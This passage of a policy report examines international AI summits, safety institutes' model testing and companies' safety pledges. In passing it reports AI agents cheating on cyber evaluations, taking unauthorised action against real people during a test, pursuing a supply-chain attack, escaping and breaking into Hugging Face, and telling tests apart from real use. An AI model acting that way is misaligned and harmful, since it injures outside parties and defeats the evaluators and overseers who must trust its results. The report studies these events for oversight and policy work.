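Delegates did discuss these dangers in private. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks, said people talked about loss of control and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever". Brakel complained in Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) that these subjects were missing from the official outcome.

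### Why did the subject change?

The summits' subject began to change before Donald Trump returned to the White House. In March 2024 a French government commission recommended a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest, a scheme to pay for computing power in developing countries, and a world AI organisation that would set binding standards. Anne Bouverot, who co-chaired the commission, later led preparations for the Paris summit. Only one of the five strands of work that Belfield lists for that summit covered trust, safety and security. The others were public goods, jobs, culture and global governance.

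Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues observed that each summit's focus largely followed the host's national priorities. Britain wanted to lead on AI safety, while France and India wanted investment and AI industries of their own.

Investment was a large part of the event for India. IAPS reports that the government announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges and another $20 billion for deep technology. Vaishnaw gave a different figure, over $200 billion within two years. Two Indian conglomerates pledged much of the money, Reliance $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. Such long-term plans would probably have gone ahead in some form without a summit, but the summit let the government present them together to a world audience. A declaration about catastrophic risk would have fitted awkwardly with that message.

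The new American government then made it much harder for the summits to return to the subject of safety. Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and his administration saw AI mainly as an industry in which the United States had to win. In New Delhi his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the country would "totally reject global governance of AI". Instead, he offered partner countries American chips and models, with help to pay for them.

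His government still endorsed the declaration. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, suggests that this may show some openness to voluntary cooperation. That is plausible, but the declaration also helped American exporters, since countries that want wider access to AI may buy it from the United States. The endorsement is therefore weak evidence that the United States would accept even a voluntary text on frontier risk.

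Developing countries had their own reasons for wanting a different agenda. Brookings describes a widespread fear that high costs, regulation or unsuitable products would shut them out of AI. Nolan reports that the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A government with almost no such infrastructure may see little point in debating how to restrain the most advanced models when its hospitals cannot use ordinary ones.

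Chinese institutions have made a similar argument. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, treats equal access as part of global governance, warns that differences in development hold back cooperation, and criticises export controls. China has an interest here because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but the complaint of poorer countries is still real.

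So access suited the United States, which wanted customers; India, which wanted investment; and China, which wanted fewer controls on technology. But limits on frontier AI would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies, and neither government wanted to accept them first.

Finally, the catastrophe that governments had warned about did not happen in the fifteen months between Bletchley and Paris, and the models became useful to hundreds of millions of people. French organisers spoke of "exaggerated anxieties" about AI, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

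Fifteen months without an AI catastrophe was weak evidence of safety. Someone who put the risk at 2% a year would have expected about a 97.5% chance of no catastrophe in that period, so its absence should hardly have changed their mind. It should have moved someone who put the risk at 50% a year, because they would have expected only about a 42% chance of that outcome. The Bletchley warning also concerned future models more than those of 2023. But ministers find it hard to keep working on a danger that voters cannot see. Concern returned quickly after visible incidents in July 2026, but the New Delhi summit had taken place five months earlier.

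The hosts' priorities seem to explain why the agenda widened, since France had chosen its direction before the American election. The change of government in Washington better explains why frontier risk disappeared from the texts. A different American government might have signed a broad statement in Paris that still had a section on thresholds.

### The case that the wider agenda was a gain

A commentary on eTrade for all, a UN-led site about digital trade and development, called the Paris summit a success despite the missing signatures. It welcomed the shift from Bletchley's focus on AI risk towards innovation and the public good. In this view, the early summits had given too much weight to one kind of danger and too little to others.

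The later summits also let more countries take part. Only 28 countries endorsed the Bletchley text, three of them African. Advanced AI will affect people in the other countries too, and their governments are more likely to support a future agreement if they helped write it.

Much of the wider agenda was practical. Less than a fifth of the world's population identifies as English-speaking, as Casovan notes in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, yet most work on AI has been in English. Better testing in other languages would help people use AI and could expose safeguards that work only in English. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, argued in New Delhi that every government and hospital using AI needs control of the "turn-on and turn-off button". A country that relies on one foreign supplier could suddenly lose an essential service.

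In the New Delhi text, governments recognised the need to retrain workers and public officials, and noted a playbook on developing the workforce. The Bletchley text barely touches this part of AGI preparation. If AI replaces a large share of office work, these plans will matter in every country, including those with no AI laboratories.

Safety was still part of the event, where Yoshua Bengio presented the latest international scientific report on AI risks. Casovan also found more emphasis on cooperation than in 2025, and thought it seemed almost like a return to the discussions at Bletchley.

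### The case that it was a loss

RUSI's article on an "AI safety winter" calls Paris a setback for managing global AI risks. The summit's programme gave companies no opportunity to report on the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. Once attention moved to other subjects, companies had less to fear from publishing a framework late or with little detail.

Other organisations could also have taken up much of the new agenda. By 2025 the UN General Assembly had passed a resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, and the AI for Good meetings already took place every year. Apart from the summits, few meetings brought American and Chinese officials together with the heads of the leading laboratories to discuss catastrophic risk. No body of similar standing took over that discussion when the summits moved to access.

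Poorer countries also lost out because the summits did not agree a threshold that obliged companies to warn foreign governments. Most of these countries have no incident response team, so warnings would have helped them more than they would have helped Britain, which has its own testers.

The loss of the work on thresholds seems more serious for AGI preparation, but it was not a necessary result of the gain. The Seoul ministerial statement covered biological weapons, small businesses and developing countries together, and India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed it. France and India could have continued the work on thresholds alongside their own priorities, if necessary in a separate document for the governments willing to sign it.

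## What lasting institutions and knowledge did the summits leave?

After the summits turned to access and investment, scientists continued two projects that had begun around the time of the Bletchley summit. One is the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence on advanced AI. The other is the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models and advise ministers. Their international network now has ten members. Both projects have survived changes of government in London and Washington, but the institutes' access to new models is much less secure.

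### A scientific report that no government has to approve

At Bletchley, governments agreed to set up an expert panel and a regular "State of the Science" report, as Ritchie and colleagues describe. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. The British government commissioned the 2026 edition, and Britain's AISI hosts its secretariat, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

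More than 30 people write the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then goes to a panel of experts nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, and to senior scientists, civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel gives technical advice only, and the writers decide which changes to make.

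Governments approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, but they have no such power over this report. Its writers can therefore be blunter and work faster, but a minister can also praise it without accepting its conclusions. China nominated a member of the report's panel for 2026. The United States is not among the 29 countries that nominated members, although many American researchers helped write the report.

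The 2025 edition covered a wide range of harms, including bias, environmental damage and breaches of privacy and copyright. For 2026 the writers kept to risks that arise at the frontier of AI, partly to complement a new UN scientific panel. Their main conclusions were:

- AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. They still failed at some much simpler tasks.
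- Several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.
- Existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control with no clear way back, but they were improving in relevant areas. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities.
- AI had not affected overall employment, but there were signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing.

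Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act early but may leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. They think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically.

The report went out of date quickly because it relied on evidence published before December 2025. By May 2026 METR had measured a model completing software tasks of just over three hours, about six times the report's figure. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July did not disprove the report's judgement on loss of control, since people could still regain control. But a minister who relied only on the report that summer would have had an outdated picture of what agents could do.

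There is little evidence that governments used the report. The British and Indian ministers responsible for AI each wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, under which a company promises to adopt a specific safeguard if a model gains a specific ability. The New Delhi Declaration, which his government published within a month, was the most visible test of the report's influence, and it included neither measure. Officials may still have used the report in private briefings, which leave no public record.

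### How an institute tests a model

Britain's AI Safety Institute began partly as an effort to help the country compete in AI. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government put £100 million into a taskforce meant to secure "sovereign capabilities" and encourage the use of reliable models, according to Ritchie and colleagues. In June, the month Sunak announced the Bletchley summit, the government shifted the taskforce's focus to safety. Sunak said that only the companies building frontier models were testing them, and that governments should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". Around the time of the summit the taskforce became the institute, with a mandate to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances.

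AISI said it had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the institute moved as fast as a technology start-up, though he would once have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong".

An evaluation usually starts when a company gives the institute access to a model, often before release. Staff choose a question and build a test to answer it. They then try to get the model's best performance by adjusting its instructions, tools and computing power. They run the test several times, because a model that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. They also read the transcripts to check that the results are genuine, which matters because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Finally, they publish the results with their limitations.

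For example, AISI staff spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy for their hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, helped review its security design. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without any login details. It had to obtain the scrambled password of the research division's main administrator, which would give it control of that division's Windows machines.

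Both OpenAI models that broke into AISI's cyber range found routes nobody had planted, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429 per success, about two and a half times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra.

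GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which is strong evidence about this particular network. A model with a true success rate of only 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in twenty. The result is weaker evidence about real companies. Besides the missing defenders and the setup error, AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The simulated network also had no cloud services, which most organisations use. However, AISI thought a larger budget or a human helper could make the models more effective.

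The NCSC published advice alongside the results, telling organisations to take outdated systems offline and to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as obsolete. Few governments could have turned a new model's test results into public advice so quickly.

Such testing is also dangerous. During a routine AISI cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they depend on. It has since tightened security around its tests but says there is more to do. A government that wants its own institute therefore needs expertise in containing models as well as testing them.

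### Why two countries can get different results

The institutes formed their network in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They have published three joint tests, which they ran mainly to learn how to test well and compare results.

| Joint test | Subject | Led by | A main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
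| November 2024 | One model on two testing platforms | United States, Britain and Singapore | Members needed to document and compare their methods |
| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages, and cybersecurity | Singapore (languages) | Models sometimes gave partial harmful instructions in Kiswahili despite disclaimers |
| July 2025 | Agents: data leaks, fraud and hacking | Singapore (leaks and fraud) and Britain (hacking) | AI judges often disagreed with people about whether an agent had behaved safely |

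The first exercise used British and Singaporean testing software on the same model so that members could discuss making the tools work together, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. In the second, members examined how well safeguards worked in languages such as Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu (*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026).

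In the third and largest exercise, members gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether they would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. In their best languages, the models behaved safely about 57% and 35% of the time, according to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The best rates in the earlier test of ordinary conversation reached about 99%. The tasks and models differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that safeguards work less well when AI carries out tasks than when it only converses.

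Two other AI models marked the agents' behaviour, and people then reviewed the marks. The AI judges disagreed with the human markers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. This could badly distort a comparison between countries. Suppose human markers at one institute would pass a model on 40% of tasks. If a second institute used an AI judge that disagreed with them on 23% of tasks, always by passing behaviour they would fail, it would report a pass rate of 63% for the same behaviour.

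Computing limits can distort results just as much. In the hacking part of the 2025 exercise, members let an agent use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes. AISI warned that more capable models might respond differently, and they did. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the old limit. An institute that had kept the 2025 limit would have stopped such a run early and recorded a failure.

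*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) presents the exercise as a way to improve testing methods more than to rank models. The shared risk thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul would require this kind of work, because two governments cannot apply the same threshold if their tests produce different results for the same model.

Progress has been slow, however. By February 2026 members had agreed that evaluations need clear objectives, repeatable methods and estimates of uncertainty, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They had not settled whether an evaluation should include a risk model, an account of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm. Without one, ministers cannot tell which test scores should concern them.

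In July, the network completed its first guidance, which covers choosing tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's abilities and keeping records (AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). It plans to focus on agents next. But in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025.

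Two members can move faster than ten. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. Britain and the United States jointly tested its hacking abilities. About a week after the release, they published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that it trailed the leading American models. Other governments could read the result before the planned download date, when it was most useful.

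### Who runs the tests?

Adan and colleagues examined what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU ran some tests of their own in later exercises, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them.

Kenya's role grew during 2025. In February its staff marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and by July they were also writing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought local concerns into the test. But the leading institute ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools, so Kenya did not gain the means to repeat the test.

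Lack of money cannot fully explain this, since Canada is rich and had a similar role. The published records do not show whether either country wanted to run models. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, but the arrangement gave the people best placed to notice the judges' mistakes little control over the scoring. India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, does not belong to the network.

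### Access that Washington can withdraw

Companies voluntarily share models with AISI for testing before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access. This was the first time the company had excluded AISI from pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had received the model.

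Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The American government wanted to secure its own systems before allies saw the models. This is reasonable when a model can find weaknesses in software, but Britain has the same reason to want early access.

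Narayan announced on 12 October that Britain had regained access, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

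The problem arose despite a written agreement. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and share access to them, and later that year they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But the agreement was between two institutes, and a later White House had other priorities. The British institute has separate partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but Microsoft and Google DeepMind's parent company are also American.

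An institute that lost all its privileged access could still download and test open-weight models without permission. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, so these tests could show roughly where the frontier had been half a year before. That would help with long-term planning, but AISI has measured hacking abilities improving so quickly that half a year is a long delay.

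### New names and narrower mandates

In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That June the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

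The British institute's work changed less than its name. Since the renaming, AISI has studied whether models would sabotage safety research and whether agents can break out of test environments, both of which bear directly on loss of control. The American institute did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, but it remained a member of the network and helped test Kimi K3.

The network's new name reflects a narrower purpose. Its members now concentrate on how to measure AI well, and their guidance does not cover which results should alarm governments or whom to warn. A technical agenda probably makes it easier for the Trump administration to stay involved, but it leaves each member to decide alone how much risk to accept.

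### What does a government gain with an institute, and without one?

AISI gives the British government independent advice and a chance to question a company's claims and prepare defences before a model is widely available. An institute can also show a government where expectations were wrong. De Zoete admitted that AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer", so ministers have good reason to plan for faster progress than their advisers predict. But AISI cannot make a company share a model or delay its release.

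A government without an institute can still use much of what others publish. AISI gives away its testing software and published measurements of two years of progress in its first Frontier AI Trends Report. Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, and testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they examined. A ministry can act on such findings without repeating the tests behind them, for example by following the NCSC's advice to take old computers offline.

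A government cannot use published work to test an unreleased model, check a company's private warning or find out how a system behaves in its own hospitals and languages. Some of this testing needs few resources. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that the two most independent were small and controlled their own resources. One of them, by Sunbird AI in Uganda, needed only about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips for its main study of speech recognition. Neither project tested for catastrophic risks, but they show that a small team can answer local questions without a foreign company's permission.

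France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to decide first which decision a test will inform, then start with light tests, and test further only if they find something. For a poor country, that could mean having a few specialists check widely used models in local languages. Adan and colleagues want the network to give every participant in a joint test direct access to the models and let each lead at least one part of the work. Kenya could then repeat its fraud tests whenever a new model reached its citizens, without waiting for Singapore or Britain to organise another joint test.

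## Did companies keep the promises they made at summits?

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul summit's safety pledge had published the plan they promised. Four of the largest signatories have since weakened the most demanding part of the pledge, a promise to stop if they could not make a model safe enough. But California law now requires large developers to publish a safety plan, and the European Union has similar rules.

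### What companies signed in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes the leading American laboratories, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and one Chinese company, Zhipu. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies joined shortly before the Paris summit: the chipmaker Nvidia, the start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

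Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company has to assess its models before releasing them and, where appropriate, before and during training. It has to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe what it will do if a model reaches one. In extreme cases, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

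Suppose a company sets its threshold at giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and tests show that its new model does so. The company can add safeguards and test again. If the model still gives that help, the company must not release it. If the danger is that someone might steal the model, the company may have to stop developing it too.

The text lets companies weaken their commitments in several ways. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", so it could set them too high to matter. It can withhold commercially sensitive details if publishing them would harm it disproportionately. It can also change its approach if it publishes its reasons. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it.

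### Twelve published and eight did not

METR keeps a list of the frameworks. Eleven had appeared by March 2025, a month after the deadline, and only Nvidia's followed by December.

| Status in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (as a draft) |
| Published a framework later in 2025 | Nvidia |
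| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Had not published a framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

IBM's document summarises its existing practices, and Samsung's covers AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Neither document is a framework for severe risks.

The Seoul summit could have prompted at most ten of the twelve frameworks, because Anthropic published its first in September 2023, before any of the summits, and OpenAI also adopted one that year. The deadline still seems to have helped, since companies published almost nothing new after it passed.

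Companies that already worked together on safety were much more likely to publish. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, did so: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only six of the other 14 signatories did. If a pledge works mainly on the most willing companies, governments still have little information about the rest.

None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework, as Zhang and colleagues point out. This is odd in the case of Zhipu, now called Z.ai, because its chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke in Seoul of the "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety" and later signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

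In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed domestic safety commitments that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strikingly similar to the Seoul text. They included DeepSeek and Alibaba, two major developers that never signed the Seoul commitments. But Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of their risk tests.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, covers seven of the larger Seoul signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks, while Z.ai and Mistral still had none. The total number of signatories with frameworks therefore remains twelve, unless one of the other six that lacked one has since published it.

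### Are companies following their frameworks?

It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework, but much harder to check whether the company is following it, partly because the frameworks are so vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and found that readers often could not tell whether a company had kept its commitments. The median framework scored about 18%, and a company could triple that score to 54% by adopting the best practices of all its competitors.

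The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found similar gaps. Few thresholds include numbers, although the Seoul text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached one. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who besides senior executives could halt a release. xAI has thresholds but no procedure that links them to decisions about release. The institute is a campaign group, but an independent panel of seven experts gave the grades, and these criticisms concern the companies' own documents.

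Vague wording in the Seoul commitments makes it hard to tell whether Google kept them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, according to Time. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers had checked the model. Companies had promised to report publicly on what their models can do and to be open about how they carry out the commitments, but the text sets no deadline for either.

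Outsiders can learn more when a company lets them see private evidence. Anthropic's framework provides for external reviews of its risk reports, and METR published a review of one section in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough. METR gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also thought, based on examples left out of the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

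METR's review gives reason not to rely on companies' published documents, even those of Anthropic, whose framework received the highest grade. It also means that the risk from Anthropic's models could rise as they improve, even if the company follows its framework exactly.

### The promise to stop

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, according to Zhang and colleagues. A company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals without making the world safer.

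The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned similar pledges, sometimes by making them depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The companies reasonably argue that if a careful laboratory stops, a careless one may overtake it and control the most powerful models. The Seoul pledge should have eased this problem, because every signatory made the same promise. It didn't, partly because important competitors had not signed and partly because no signatory could verify that another had stopped. Each company had also set its own thresholds, so two laboratories with equally dangerous models might have disagreed about whether either needed to stop.

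Whether these changes broke the Seoul promise is debatable. The text lets companies revise their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic did explain. Still, a promise to stop only if competitors do the same gives little protection during a race, when governments would need it most.

METR's policy director worried about a "frog-boiling effect" at Anthropic. Without clear lines for a model to cross, the danger could grow gradually without any single step seeming to justify a halt. Frequent revisions make such a gradual increase harder to spot. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them from February 2026 onwards. Some revision is sensible when models change so quickly, but outsiders now have to work out which promise applied on which date.

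### How did companies do on earlier promises?

Companies made a separate set of promises to the White House, beginning in 2023. By July 2024, 16 had signed up to eight commitments on subjects such as testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the original wording. They searched the companies' own documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each question.

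Companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, and all six also published frameworks after Seoul.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score here was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

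Wang and colleagues gave credit only for what companies disclosed, so these scores don't show that 11 companies left their models unprotected. A company has good reason to keep some of its defences secret. But the White House had set up no way to check, so the public could not tell whether a company had secret defences or none. A few signatories also hardly develop models, so the commitment made little sense for them.

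Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want commitments to fit each company's business, and suggest that companies report progress, for example after six months. By this standard, the Seoul promise to publish a framework was fairly well designed, since METR could list the companies that hadn't published one. Most of the other Seoul promises, such as to invest in security and "work toward information sharing", have the same weakness as the White House ones.

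At Bletchley, four major developers also agreed to let governments test their models before release, a promise that outsiders struggled to check. By late April 2024, three of them had reportedly not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). Cooperation improved later that year, but access could still lapse, as it did when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without British testing.

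### New Delhi: usage data and languages

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, announced on 19 February 2026, contain two promises. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, the signatories include Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, which had all signed commitments in Seoul.

The first promise is that companies will publish anonymised, combined data on how people use their AI systems, Nolan reported. Their deadline is the next summit, according to The Asia Group. The Indian government wants the data to inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity, the Global Government Forum reported. The data could help a finance ministry see in which occupations people are handing work to AI before the effects appear in tax receipts. But customer data would not show how much of the companies' own research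 AI is doing.

The second promise is to improve and test AI in under-represented languages. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call this a clear but nonbinding requirement and see it as the result of years of research and advocacy.

Most safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The paper adds that tests of whether models help with hacking or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons are especially concentrated in English. An attacker could translate a forbidden request into a language in which the model has had little safety training, or mix two languages in one request to get past a filter.

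Good tests for these dangers are hard to write. The forum says testers need to know how much a model helps someone beyond what they could already find in their own language. That takes native speakers who are also experts in a field such as biology, and there are few of them. Translating an English test costs less but can miss local meanings. A company could probably keep its New Delhi promise just by testing ordinary conversation in Hindi and Tamil.

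Companies promised much less in New Delhi than in Seoul. The New Delhi commitments include no thresholds and no promise to stop. The first clear test of compliance will come in Geneva in June 2027, when the usage data is due.

### From a promise to a legal duty

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to follow it. After Seoul, a company that ignored its own framework risked embarrassment, but since 1 January 2026 it has also risked a fine in California. New York has passed a nearly identical law that takes effect a year later, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations, according to Zhang and colleagues. Even $3 million is a small sum for the largest developers, so they may worry more about bad publicity and lawsuits.

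The European Union's AI Act instead places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, and the EU's code of practice, completed in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, according to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu. Developers of those models must prepare a "safety and security framework", which a speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* described as another name for the frameworks companies already had.

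| | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish by February 2025 | Prepare before putting a model on the market | Publish and follow |
| Thresholds | Each company chooses its own | Tiers based on measurable capabilities, at least one of them beyond current models | Each company chooses its own |
| Reports of serious incidents | No deadline | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
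| Penalty | None | None in the code itself, but the EU can enforce the AI Act | Up to $1 million |

Companies can choose whether to sign the EU code, but they must obey the AI Act either way. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the code, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must therefore show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The code may achieve with Mistral what the Seoul deadline did not, if Mistral's models are advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply.

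The laws also fill gaps the companies left. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. California now requires it to report such incidents, but defines them narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or catastrophic harm that has already occurred. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so that case could qualify only under the fourth. That category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

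Velasco and colleagues say that the EU code built on commitments made at the summits. They wrote before the code was finished, but the final text supports their claim, because it has the same "if-then" design as the Seoul pledge. The California law has that design too.

However, that design is older than the summits. Anthropic developed the first framework with METR, and legislators could have copied it directly. The EU would also have needed a code in any case, because the AI Act provides for one. The Seoul summit did spread the idea quickly to companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and got them to endorse it in public. A company can hardly tell a legislature that a duty is unworkable after promising to do the same thing voluntarily. The summit probably made the laws easier to write and harder to oppose, though it is difficult to prove that it changed any votes.

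California's law is the strongest evidence that a summit can change what companies have to do. Britain's AI Security Institute is more directly linked to a summit, but it can only ask companies for access, whereas California can fine them. There is much weaker evidence that a summit can hold companies to their promise to stop. California requires a company to follow its own framework but lets the company rewrite it, and Anthropic removed its commitment to pause about a month after the law took effect.

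The new rules also have little effect on Chinese signatories that don't offer advanced models in Europe or the American states concerned. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require frameworks too, and to make developers test for catastrophic risks. China already requires companies to assess the security of many public AI services before release, so its regulators could add these tests to that process without waiting for another summit.

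## Is the criticism that summits achieve little correct?

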